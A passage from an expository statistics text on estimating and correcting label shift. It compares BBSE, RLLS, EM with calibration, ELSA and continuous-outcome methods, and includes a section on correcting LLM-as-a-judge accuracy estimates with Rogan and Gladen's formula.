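To test the estimates, Lipton and colleagues created artificial shifts in MNIST by choosing how many images of each digit to include. They compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which weights the source so that its covariates resemble the target's. BBSE's error fell faster as the datasets grew. Kernel mean matching has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every case, and they could not run it on more than about 8,000 cases. BBSE did worse on very small datasets because it had to set aside half the data.

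They also applied BBSE to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, where kernel mean matching was not feasible. Label shift held by construction in all these experiments, because the researchers drew images of the same class from the same pool.

### Shrinking unreliable estimates

With little data, the estimated confusion matrix may be nearly singular, and small errors in the counts can then produce very large or negative ratios. As a crude safeguard, BBSE sets every ratio to 1, which means no correction, if the matrix's smallest singular value is below a chosen threshold. Lipton and colleagues also replace negative ratios with zero before using them as weights.

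Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, developed a more gradual approach called RLLS. They write each density ratio as 1 + θ, so that θ is zero for an outcome whose frequency has not changed. They then choose the list of θ values that minimises

‖Cθ - b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where b is the share of each prediction in the target minus its share in the source. The first part measures how badly the ratios fit the predictions. The second is a penalty that favours small shifts, and the number Δ sets its strength. The penalty uses the length of θ, not its square, because squaring would pull large shifts too far towards zero.

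RLLS then multiplies the estimated θ by a number λ between 0 and 1. In the flu and pneumonia example above, λ = 0.5 changes the ratios from 1.6, 1/3 and 0.5 to 1.3, 2/3 and 0.75. The estimated target frequencies are then 65%, 20% and 15%, halfway between the source's frequencies and the full correction. This biases the estimates if the full correction is right, but it also halves the effect of random errors.

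The error bound for θ, before this second step, requires no minimum sample size. The part that comes from the target sample also no longer contains the factor k, although σ still tends to fall as the number of outcomes grows. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues propose a simple rule for λ. Ignoring logarithms, they apply the full correction if the number of target cases is at least

1 / (θ_max² (σ - 1/√n_P)²),

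where θ_max is the largest shift the researcher expects, and otherwise apply none. With 10,000 source cases and a θ_max of 1, the rule requires about 120 target cases if σ is 0.1 and 2,500 if it is 0.03. A poor classifier therefore needs far more target data before its correction is worth using.

An experiment on MNIST gave similar results. The source had 1,000 images, and five of the digits made up only 1% of them each. In the target, all digits were equally common. With very few target images, a classifier trained without correction was the most accurate. A partial correction was best with between 10 and 500 target images, and the full correction was best with more than 1,000.

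RLLS was more accurate than BBSE throughout the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, especially for large shifts and small samples. But the penalty that worked best was a hundredth of the one in the theory, so researchers have to tune it. In some cases the uncorrected classifier beat both methods. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues declined to draw a general conclusion about real data, which usually violate the label shift assumption. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for data that only approximately satisfy the assumption, nevertheless uses RLLS by default to estimate the target's frequencies.

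### When language models grade answers

Researchers have recently begun using the same correction to evaluate AI. Developers often have one language model, the judge, grade the answers of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. The outcome is whether an answer is correct, and the judge's verdict is the test. The source is a small set of answers that people have also graded, and the target is a large set that only the judge has graded.

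Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply Rogan and Gladen's formula to this problem. In one example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, the judge accepts 45% + 15% = 60% of the model's answers. The uncorrected score is too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above it, so it understates the differences between models.

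The researchers tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers estimated its error rates using 10% of the human choices. Across six models, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the trials.

It might be better to have people grade a random sample of the target's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that a judge equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers has to be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the same number of human grades, however many answers it grades. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

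### Why label shift matters for the choice of correction

A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, measures how much the judge overstates accuracy on the human-graded answers and subtracts that amount from the judge's score on the rest. This works if both sets contain the same share of correct answers. In the example above, the judge gives a score of 60% when the true accuracy is 50%. If the human-graded answers are also 50% correct, the overstatement is 10 points and the estimate is 50%, as it should be. If they are 75% correct, the judge does not overstate their accuracy, and the estimate stays at 60%. If they are 25% correct, the overstatement is 20 points and the estimate falls to 40%. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 50% in all three cases.

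Lee, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, also varied the share of correct answers in the human-graded set and called this robustness "a genuine advantage" of the confusion-matrix approach. Researchers can therefore choose the mix of answers that people grade, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an approximate rule for doing so. The judge in the example makes more mistakes on incorrect answers, so if it accepts half of the target's answers, the rule is to grade about 17 incorrect answers for every 10 correct ones.

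The drawback of Rogan and Gladen's estimate is lower precision when no shift has occurred. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its variance in large samples is then larger than that of prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena data for Claude Opus 4 and three competitors. For each pair of models, they had only 41 to 49 human choices for estimating the errors of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Rogan and Gladen's formula gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which is too wide to be of much use for a win rate. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference gave intervals of 27 to 30 points with about the right coverage. The uncorrected intervals were worse than either, and for some combinations of judge and models they never contained the true win rate. Chen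 and colleagues left label shift to future work.

Too few human grades can make the correction fail. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For Amazon products, the corrected rates were between 44.4% and 65.4%. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the estimate of specificity depended on three titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

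### Error rates that depend on who wrote the answer

All these uses of Rogan and Gladen's formula assume that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in the source and the target. Label shift guarantees this, but the assumption is slightly weaker than label shift, because the answers may look different as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues justify the assumption by the common practice of using the same judge and instructions for both sets, but the error rates can still differ if some answers are harder to grade than others.

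*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper are similar. On hand-labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these error rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and they acknowledge that the correction assumes the rates are constant across all of them.

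*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when the error rates differ. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The "shared" correction used the same error rates for both models, and the "separate" correction used each model's own.

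| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared | Separate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | -12.7 | -33.0 | -0.2 [-63.5, 52.8] |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | -11.5 | -21.8 | -6.6 [-64.1, 34.6] |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | -4.6 | -8.9 | -3.7 [-17.6, 8.1] |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | -3.8 | -5.7 | -0.8 [-8.6, 7.2] |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction made it look much worse than the uncorrected scores did. The 95% intervals for the shared estimates excluded zero, so a researcher would have confidently concluded that Gemma was the worse model.

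When two models share the same error rates, the formula gives a corrected difference equal to the uncorrected difference divided by J, so if J is positive, the correction can enlarge a difference but never reverse its sign. The figures match a correction that uses the error rates for Qwen's answers, since Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 on Qwen's biology answers and -12.7/0.382 is about -33. Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.094, barely better than guessing, so the correction treated its verdicts on Gemma as far more reliable than they were.

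Using separate error rates for each model avoids this mistake, but in biology the intervals are too wide to show which model is better. Tuned prediction-powered inference, also with separate human grades for each model, got the sign of the difference right in biology but estimated its size at 13 to 15 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. In biology this would have clearly revealed the problem, because the intervals for the difference were far from zero. In mathematics the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a significant difference between two models that were almost equally accurate. The check also requires human grades for both models' answers, so it brings back much of the grading that shared error rates were meant to avoid.

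## Maximum likelihood and the need for calibrated probabilities

In their simplest forms, BBSE and RLLS treat a patient with a 51% predicted probability of pneumonia the same as one with a 99% probability, because the classifier predicts pneumonia for both. An older method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses each patient's probabilities instead. If a researcher knew the target's outcome frequencies, the updating formula would give the correct probabilities for every target case, and averaging those probabilities would give back the frequencies. The researcher knows neither, so the method starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

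### Guess, update, average, repeat

1. Guess that the target has the same outcome frequencies as the source.
2. Apply the updating formula to each target case, using the guess in place of q(y).
3. Average the updated probabilities over all target cases. The averages are the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general technique for fitting models when some data are missing, in this case the target's outcomes. Machine-learning researchers often call the method MLLS, for "maximum likelihood label shift".

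Suppose half of the source patients have a disease, and the source model gives four target patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first guess is 0.5, which changes nothing, so the new guess is the plain average, 0.375. In the second round, the density ratios are 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 for disease and 0.625/0.5 = 1.25 for its absence. The first patient's probability becomes

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 1.25 × 0.1) = 0.844.

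| Round | Guess | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.844 | 0.205 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.310 |
| 3 | 0.310 | 0.802 | 0.162 | 0.101 | 0.048 | 0.278 |
| 4 | 0.278 | 0.776 | 0.142 | 0.088 | 0.041 | 0.262 |
| 5 | 0.262 | 0.761 | 0.132 | 0.081 | 0.038 | 0.253 |
| Limit | 0.243 | 0.743 | 0.121 | 0.074 | 0.034 | 0.243 |

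The estimate settles at 0.243 after about a dozen rounds. The first round's estimate is inaccurate because it is the average of the source model's probabilities, which still partly reflects the source's prevalence.

Four patients are too few for a useful estimate. The usual large-sample approximation, which is rough here, gives a 95% interval of 0 to 91%. Without the first patient, the estimate would fall to zero. With 400 patients whose probabilities followed the same pattern, the estimate would still be 0.243, but its standard error would be about 3 percentage points instead of 32. Even this smaller standard error is calculated on the assumption that the source model is exactly right.

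### The likelihood and its maximum

Under label shift, the density of a target case with covariates x is

q(x) = p(x) Σ rho(y) p(y | x).

The log-likelihood of n target cases is therefore

Σ ln p(xᵢ) + Σ ln [Σ (q(y)/p(y)) p(y | xᵢ)],

where the outer sums run over the cases and the inner one over the outcomes. The first part does not contain the target's frequencies, so only the second matters. The researcher looks for the frequencies q(y) that make it as large as possible, and no round of EM ever lowers it. Like BBSE, the method avoids estimating p(x | y).

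Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this can't happen. The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the outcome frequencies, so it is concave and every local maximum is also a global one. The starting guess must give every outcome a positive frequency, because each update multiplies by the current guess and an outcome that starts at zero stays there.

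A concave function can reach its maximum at more than one point. Here that can happen only if raising the frequencies of some outcomes and lowering others can leave the likelihood of every target case unchanged. This is possible with the four diseases with overlapping symptoms in the previous section. With two outcomes, the maximum is unique if at least one target case has a source probability that differs from the source's prevalence.

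*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with large samples and calibrated probabilities, EM recovers the target frequencies if the confusion matrix is invertible. BBSE has the same requirement, but for EM the matrix is computed from average probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough. A model that gives every patient the source's prevalence is perfectly calibrated, but all target frequencies then have the same likelihood, so EM cannot identify the correct ones.

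### The first comparison with confusion matrices

Saerens and colleagues compared EM with inverting a confusion matrix on their simulated data, where the two classes were equally common in the source. When the first class made up 10% of the test set, EM's estimates averaged 14.7% and the confusion matrix's averaged 18.1%. When it made up 90%, the averages were 85.6% and 80.9%. In three medical data sets, 20% of the test cases belonged to the first class. EM's estimates were closer for diabetes (24.8% against 31.3%) and breast cancer (18.0% against 26.2%), but not for liver disorders (24.6% against 21.5%).

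The comparison probably favors EM. Saerens and colleagues computed the confusion matrix on the same cases they used to train the network, which tends to make the correction too small. This would help explain why the confusion-matrix estimates in the simulation were too close to the source's 50%. EM's estimates were also too close to 50%, which they attribute to a bias in the network.

The likelihood also provides a test for a shift. With k outcomes and no shift, twice the difference between the maximum log-likelihood and the log-likelihood at the source's frequencies should follow a chi-squared distribution with k - 1 degrees of freedom. In the simulation, this test was significant at the 1% level in all ten runs at every shifted prevalence and in none of the ten runs without a shift. For the four patients above, the statistic is 0.54 and the p-value is 0.46.

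### How miscalibration biases the estimate

EM assumes the model's probabilities are correct and, unlike BBSE, doesn't use labelled source cases to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and half of the source patients have the disease. A calibrated model would give a probability of disease of 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one. An overconfident model gives 90% and 10%. If the target's prevalence is 10%, then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of target patients test positive. The overconfident model implies a positive rate of 0.9v + 0.1(1 - v) at prevalence v, and the likelihood is highest when this rate equals 26%. EM therefore converges to 20%, twice the true prevalence, however many patients the target sample contains.

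If s is the true sensitivity and specificity, and f is the model's probability after a positive result, the error in the prevalence is

(s - f)(2v - 1) / (2f - 1),

as long as the estimate stays between 0 and 1. Garg and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for a classifier of this kind. The error grows with the miscalibration and with the size of the shift. At v = 50% it is zero, so a researcher who tried EM on held-out source cases would get the right answer and notice nothing wrong.

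For larger problems, Garg and colleagues split the error into two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of target cases n grows. The other is proportional to the model's calibration error, so more target cases do not reduce it. Calibrating the model on more source cases does, but only down to the smallest error that the calibration method can achieve.

The predictions must be calibrated so that, among source cases with the same full list of predicted probabilities, each outcome occurs with exactly its predicted probability. Garg and colleagues show that calibrating each outcome's probability separately is not enough.

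### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident. A network computes a score for each outcome and converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides every score by the same number T before this conversion. In the example above, T = 1.585 turns 90% into 80% and 10% into 20%, which removes the bias.

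Alexandari and colleagues noticed that temperature scaling often leaves the average predicted probabilities different from the true class frequencies. They added a constant for each outcome:

p(i | x) = exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ).

In bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), the researcher chooses T and a constant for each outcome to make the outcomes of held-out source cases as probable as possible. With the best constants, the average predicted probability of each outcome equals its frequency among those cases, which temperature scaling alone doesn't guarantee. Vector scaling is more flexible because it has a separate multiplier for each score as well as a constant.

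They tested these corrections on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and retinal photographs that doctors had graded from healthy to severe diabetic eye disease. They created the shifts by resampling, which ensured that the label shift assumption held. The table gives the median squared error of the density ratios, multiplied by 1,000, for the largest samples and a severe shift in each data set.

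| Data set | EM, uncalibrated | EM, temperature scaling | EM, BCTS | RLLS, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.16 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 2.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.95 | 6.93 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,716 | 305 | 116 | 288 |
| Retinas | 56.7 | 52.7 | 10.4 | 23.5 |

An entry of 0.22 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.015 in a density ratio, and an entry of 116 to about 0.34. EM was worse than RLLS on all four without calibration, but better on all four with BCTS. On CIFAR-10, the error of uncalibrated EM was almost nine times that of RLLS. Vector scaling gave similar results to BCTS, and calibration helped RLLS much less than it helped EM.

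There were exceptions. On CIFAR-100 with a mild shift and the largest samples, RLLS had a lower error (73) than EM (88) even when both used BCTS. When the proportion of healthy retinas fell from 73% to 50%, EM beat RLLS without calibration.

### Which source frequencies to use

EM divides by the source's outcome frequencies, which a researcher can obtain by counting the outcomes of held-out cases or by averaging the model's predictions for them. Alexandari and colleagues recommend averaging. They prove that, with unlimited data and no shift, EM returns the frequencies it started from only if those are the average predictions. If a researcher used counted frequencies with a biased model, EM would estimate a shift even though none had happened.

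Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report the opposite in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. In their experiments, counting worked better when the model was uncalibrated or had only a simple calibration. The disagreement does not matter for BCTS, because its constants make the two sets of frequencies equal on the cases used for calibration.

Neither the actual outcome frequencies in the source nor the model's average prediction is always the right value to enter as the source frequencies. If half of the source has the disease and a model doubles everybody's odds of it, the exact remedy is to enter source odds of 2:1 instead of the actual 1:1. The average prediction generally matches neither of these. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) states the general rule that the source frequencies must be consistent with the model's probabilities.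 For a model that has had no training on the task, those are the frequencies implicit in its answers.

### The information lost in a confusion matrix

Garg and colleagues place EM and BBSE in one framework. BBSE's equation for the classifier's predictions also holds for any other quantity z that a researcher computes from the covariates:

Σ p(z, y) rho(y) = q(z)

for every value of z. BBSE takes z to be the predicted outcome and solves the equations directly. EM takes z to be the full list of predicted probabilities, which has too many possible values for that. It finds the density ratios that bring the two sides as close as possible in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the same as maximising the likelihood.

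The methods therefore differ in how much of each prediction they keep and in how they match the distributions. To find out which difference matters, Garg and colleagues built a hybrid that uses EM's likelihood with BBSE's coarse predictions. In the earlier example with flu and pneumonia, the classifier predicted pneumonia for 22% of source patients, and 14% of all source patients both received this prediction and had the disease. The hybrid would give everyone with that prediction a 14/22 = 64% probability of pneumonia, which is automatically calibrated but ignores whether the network had given them 51% or 99%.

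On simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the hybrid did about as well as BBSE. Ordinary EM with BCTS did better than both, with a squared error between a tenth and a half of BBSE's, depending on the shift. Garg and colleagues conclude that BBSE does worse because it discards information, not because it solves linear equations.

The size of this loss depends on how common the outcome is in the target. Suppose a covariate is normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 1 in sick people and -1 in healthy people. A researcher could use each person's exact probability of being sick or only whether the covariate is above zero. To match the precision of the exact probabilities in large samples, the coarse version needs about 18% more people from the target if half of the target is sick, and almost five times as many if 1% is. In a mostly healthy population, a few very high values are strong evidence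 of disease, but the coarse version treats them like any other value above zero.

Garg and colleagues used the same two distributions and sorted the exact probabilities into different numbers of bins. More bins gave smaller errors. With real data, adding bins eventually stops helping, because a researcher has to estimate the outcome frequencies in each bin from a limited number of source cases.

### Moment equations that need no calibration

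Calibration takes extra work, and Zong and colleagues point out that the performance of MLLS depends greatly on which calibration method the researcher picks. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023) proposed *ELSA* to avoid this step. Their starting point is an equation that holds for any function h of the covariates under label shift:

E_P[rho(Y) h(X)] = E_Q[h(X)].

The left side is an average over the source, with each case weighted by rho(Y), and the right side is an average over the target. Because the left side uses the recorded outcomes, the equation holds even if h comes from a badly calibrated model. A poor choice of h makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it in large samples. In the overconfident test example, the equation gives the correct prevalence of 10% whether the model reports 80% or 90% after a positive result.

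BBSE with averaged probabilities is the special case in which h is the list of predicted probabilities. Tian and colleagues looked for a better h with semiparametric theory, which lets p(x | y) have any shape and uses influence functions to find valid equations for the density ratios. For k outcomes they use k - 1 functions,

hᵢ(x) = [p(i | x) - p(k | x)] / [E(rho(Y)² | x)/π + E(rho(Y) | x)/(1 - π)],

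where both averages are over source cases with covariates x, and π is the source's share of all cases in the two samples. The denominator reflects the sampling noise from each sample, so covariates with noisier contributions count less. The last density ratio follows from the requirement that the target's frequencies add up to one.

With h fixed, these equations are linear in the density ratios. Because the ratios also appear in h, the researcher starts with a guess, calculates h, solves the equations for new ratios and repeats until they stop changing. Although ELSA stands for "Efficient Label Shift Adaptation", Tian and colleagues replaced the theoretically best numerator, which is complicated, with a simple difference. They leave finding the optimal function to future work.

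On MNIST, with 5,000 cases from each population and a moderate shift, ELSA's squared error was 0.00088, compared with 0.00157 for RLLS. On CIFAR-10, ELSA without calibration was about as accurate as EM with the best calibration, and calibrating the model first made little difference to ELSA's accuracy. ELSA took less than 2.5 seconds on a laptop, compared with about 10 seconds for EM with BCTS and more than 20 for EM with vector scaling. The time saved matters mainly to someone who has to repeat the correction often.

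Tian and colleagues also prove that the errors of ELSA's estimates approach a normal distribution as both samples grow. They can calculate its variance, which gives standard errors for the density ratios. Their main experiments measure the size of the errors but not the coverage of the resulting confidence intervals.

Chow developed a related method, SELSE, and proved that, in large samples, it has the smallest variance of any method in a broad family that includes EM and the confusion-matrix methods. In Chow's experiments, its advantage was greatest when the target sample was much larger than the source sample.

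Some researchers avoid predicted probabilities. In *Positive unlabeled data and prior shift estimation*, Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre consider source data made up of known cases of a disease and a sample of people whose disease status is unrecorded. They estimate the target's prevalence by matching the covariate distributions directly, and give an error bound that researchers can compute from the data.

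### How the methods compare now

EM with BCTS was the leading method in 2020. It is still a standard comparison in 2026, but newer methods have outperformed it on some benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method called LEIP on MNIST and CIFAR-10. LEIP first counts the most probable outcomes of the cases the classifier is surest about. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least certain, updates each one's probabilities with the frequencies counted so far, and adds its most probable outcome to the count. Finally, it updates all the cases with the resulting frequencies and counts again.

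For severe shifts on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 held-out source cases, the average squared errors in thousandths were:

| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| BCTS | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

LEIP beat both other methods on both data sets in every setting that used BCTS or vector scaling. The uncalibrated results match the older finding that RLLS is safer for severe shifts when a researcher can't calibrate the model.

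LEIP's success may depend on images that are easy to classify. In the earlier example of a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, a patient who tests positive has a 31% probability of disease when the target prevalence is 10%. "Healthy" is then the most probable outcome for every patient, so LEIP's final count would put the prevalence at zero even if it had started from the correct 10%. EM avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities themselves.

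Researchers in quantification, who call EM "EMQ" or "SLD", usually test it on more varied data. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) used ten tabular data sets, four kinds of classifier and test samples of 250 cases with prevalences from 0 to 100%. One of the methods compared with EM was KDEy, which uses labelled source cases to estimate how the predicted probabilities are distributed for each outcome, then finds the mixture of these distributions that best matches the target, so it doesn't have to assume that the probabilities are calibrated. The table gives the average error in the estimated prevalence, in percentage points, for three of the data sets with logistic regression as the classifier. "Adjusted averages" is the confusion-matrix method with predicted probabilities.

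| Data set | Counting predictions | Adjusted averages | EM | EM, BCTS | KDEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmc.3 | 32.3 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| yeast | 23.9 | 7.9 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| semeion | 13.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

All of the corrections are much better than counting predictions, and the differences among them are mostly small. EM with BCTS is best on two of these data sets, and KDEy is best on the third.

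Moreo also measured how well calibrated the predictions were in the target after each correction. EM with BCTS had the best average rank of 16 methods, just ahead of plain EM. But EM with BCTS did badly with naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for poor calibration. On the yeast data, its calibration error was 35.1, the same as without BCTS, compared with 11.8 for a standard calibration that ignores the shift. Calibrating the model for the target before running EM could make calibration worse. On one data set with logistic regression, it raised the error from 1.0 to 23.8. Moreo suggests this is probably because EM needs probabilities that are calibrated for the source, since it adjusts for the target itself.

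Combining methods is another option. For LeQua 2024, a public competition in quantification, Luth and colleagues averaged the estimates from EM and two distribution-matching methods because this average had the lowest error in their own tests.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) compares EM with a method called PQ on antibody data. PQ's estimates were slightly more precise, and the two methods had similar absolute errors. The paper also examines models whose log odds are all too high or too low by the same amount. As this bias grew, several methods had larger errors and worse coverage, so their intervals no longer reliably reflected the uncertainty.

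## Continuous outcomes and valid confidence intervals for the target

The methods in the last two sections estimate one density ratio for each outcome, so they need the number of possible outcomes to be small. Many outcomes are continuous or take too many values for this. *ReTaSA* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. Doctors are more likely to transfer patients with high scores to large hospitals, so a model fitted at a large hospital may predict badly in a small clinic.

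Sorting the scores into a few bins doesn't fully solve the problem, because label shift can also change the mix of scores within a bin, and with it the covariates of the patients there.

When Y is continuous, rho(y) is a whole curve. Zong and colleagues avoided estimating it for survival times by assuming a model for the target. Without such a model, a researcher has to recover the curve from the covariates or find an estimate that doesn't depend on it.

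### Why the density ratio is hard to recover

Under label shift, the curve solves the integral equation

q(x) = p(x) ∫ p(y | x) rho(y) dy.

The researcher can estimate q(x) from the target, and p(x) and p(y | x) from the source, so rho is the only unknown. If the completeness condition holds, only one curve solves the equation exactly. But the equation is ill-posed, which means small errors in q(x) can cause large errors in the solution.

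The blood sugar meter from an earlier section shows why. Its readings equal the true level plus a normally distributed error with variance 1, so the distribution of readings is a blurred version of the distribution of true levels. Suppose the distribution of true levels contains a small regular wave with peaks 2 units apart. In the readings, the wave has only 0.7% of its original height. If the peaks are 1 unit apart, the blurring divides the height by about 370 million.

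To reconstruct the true levels, the researcher has to reverse the blurring, and doing so multiplies these waves by 139 and by 370 million. The readings in any sample contain random waves of every length, so the reconstruction would be almost entirely magnified noise. A larger sample reduces the noise, but Kim and colleagues point out that some error always remains.

### Estimating the whole curve

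*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) extends kernel mean matching to label shift by making each source case's weight depend on its outcome. The computation is slow for large samples. Lee and colleagues say that doubling the source sample multiplies the work by four, while Wen, Betken and Hang say it multiplies the work by eight in *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation* (2024).

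The method of Nguyen, Christoffel and Sugiyama (2016) also matches the two covariate distributions, but Lee and colleagues note that it needs a parametric model for Y given X. Kim and colleagues add that neither method came with a proof that its estimates approach the true curve as the samples grow.

Kim and colleagues' own method, ReTaSA, stabilises the equation with a penalty. Write r(y) for rho(y) - 1, which is zero where an outcome is equally common in both populations, and η(x) for q(x)/p(x) - 1. The integral equation then states that the average of r(Y) among source cases with covariates x equals η(x). If Tr denotes that average, ReTaSA looks for the curve r that minimises

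‖Tr - η‖² + α‖r‖².

The first part measures how badly the curve fits the covariates, and the second favours small shifts, much like the penalty in RLLS. Suppose blurring shrinks some feature of r to a fraction s of its size. Solving the equation exactly would divide the blurred feature by s, but the penalised solution multiplies it by s/(s² + α). With α = 0.01, a broad feature with s = 0.9 keeps 99% of its true size. For a fine feature with s = 0.0072, the penalised solution multiplies the noise by 0.7 instead of 139, but it also almost erases real features this fine.

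The researcher estimates η and the averages by smoothing the data, then solves one linear equation for each source case. Kim and colleagues prove that the estimated curve approaches the true curve if the true curve is smooth enough. They use the estimated curve to weight the source cases when refitting a predictive model.

### An estimate that tolerates a wrong density ratio

Someone who wants only the target's average outcome, θ, doesn't need the whole curve. The obvious estimate is the source average of rho(Y) times Y, which is wrong if rho is wrong. Lee and colleagues' doubly flexible estimator instead uses a function of the covariates, b(X), whose average among cases with outcome y is exactly y:

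E[b(X) | Y = y] = y.

Let rho* be any guess at the density ratio. The estimator adds the source average of rho*(Y){Y - b(X)} to the target average of b(X). In large samples, the two parts are

E_P[rho*(Y){Y - b(X)}] = E_P[rho*(Y){Y - E(b(X) | Y)}] = 0,

E_Q[b(X)] = E_Q[E(b(X) | Y)] = E_Q[Y] = θ.

The guess multiplies a term that averages zero at every outcome, so the guess cancels even if it is badly wrong. The second line uses label shift, because b has to average y in both the target and the source.

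For the blood sugar meter, b(X) is the reading itself, because the meter's errors average zero at every true level. An ordinary prediction doesn't have this property. With a source mean of 10 and a variance of 4, the best prediction is 2 + 0.8x, which pulls readings towards the source's mean. If the target's mean is 15, the readings average 15 but the predictions average 14.

Rogan and Gladen's correction has the same structure. For a test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, b is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 after a positive result and -0.1/0.7 = -0.14 after a negative one. It averages 1 among people with the disease and 0 among people without it. If 24% of the target test positive, b averages 20% across the target, the corrected prevalence from before.

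### Influence functions and the best choice of b

With several covariates, many functions b satisfy the condition, and some give more precise estimates than others. Lee and colleagues compare them using influence functions. An influence function gives one observation's contribution to an estimator's error in large samples. For an average of n outcomes, the influence function is y - θ, where θ is the mean, so a person whose outcome is 3 units above the mean raises the estimate by 3/n. The squared standard error is the variance of the influence function divided by n, so the most precise estimator has the influence function with the smallest variance.

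Lee and colleagues derive all the influence functions for θ under label shift. Apart from an arbitrary constant, a source case contributes rho(y){y - b(x)} and a target case contributes b(x) - θ, each divided by its sample's share of the data. The function b always satisfies the condition above, so any well-behaved estimator of θ relies on such a function, at least implicitly.

This form also sets a minimum for the standard error. Among units with outcome y, the average of b(X) is y, so b(X) varies at least as much in the target as Y does. Even with unlimited source data, no estimate of θ can have a smaller large-sample standard error than the average of the target's actual outcomes would have if we could observe them.

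The most precise choice of b has the form

b(x) = E[a(Y) rho(Y) | x] / {E[rho(Y)² | x] + (π/(1 - π)) E[rho(Y) | x]},

where the averages are over source cases with covariates x, and π is the source's share of all cases. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a guess for rho. The simplest is 1, meaning no shift.
2. Choose a working model for Y given X in the source, and use it to calculate the averages in the formula.
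3. Find the function a for which b averages y among source cases with outcomes near y.
4. Put the guess and the resulting b into the estimator.

With a guess of 1, b is a prediction of a(Y), up to a constant factor. In the meter example, a(y) is 1.25y - 2.5 up to the same factor, so a level of 15 becomes 16.25. This moves the outcomes away from the source's mean by just enough to undo the predictions' pull towards it.

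Step 3 requires solving another ill-posed integral equation, which Lee and colleagues do with an iterative method. The instability is less harmful here because b is a blurred version of a, so a wave in a that blurring hides also disappears from b.

### Double flexibility and double robustness

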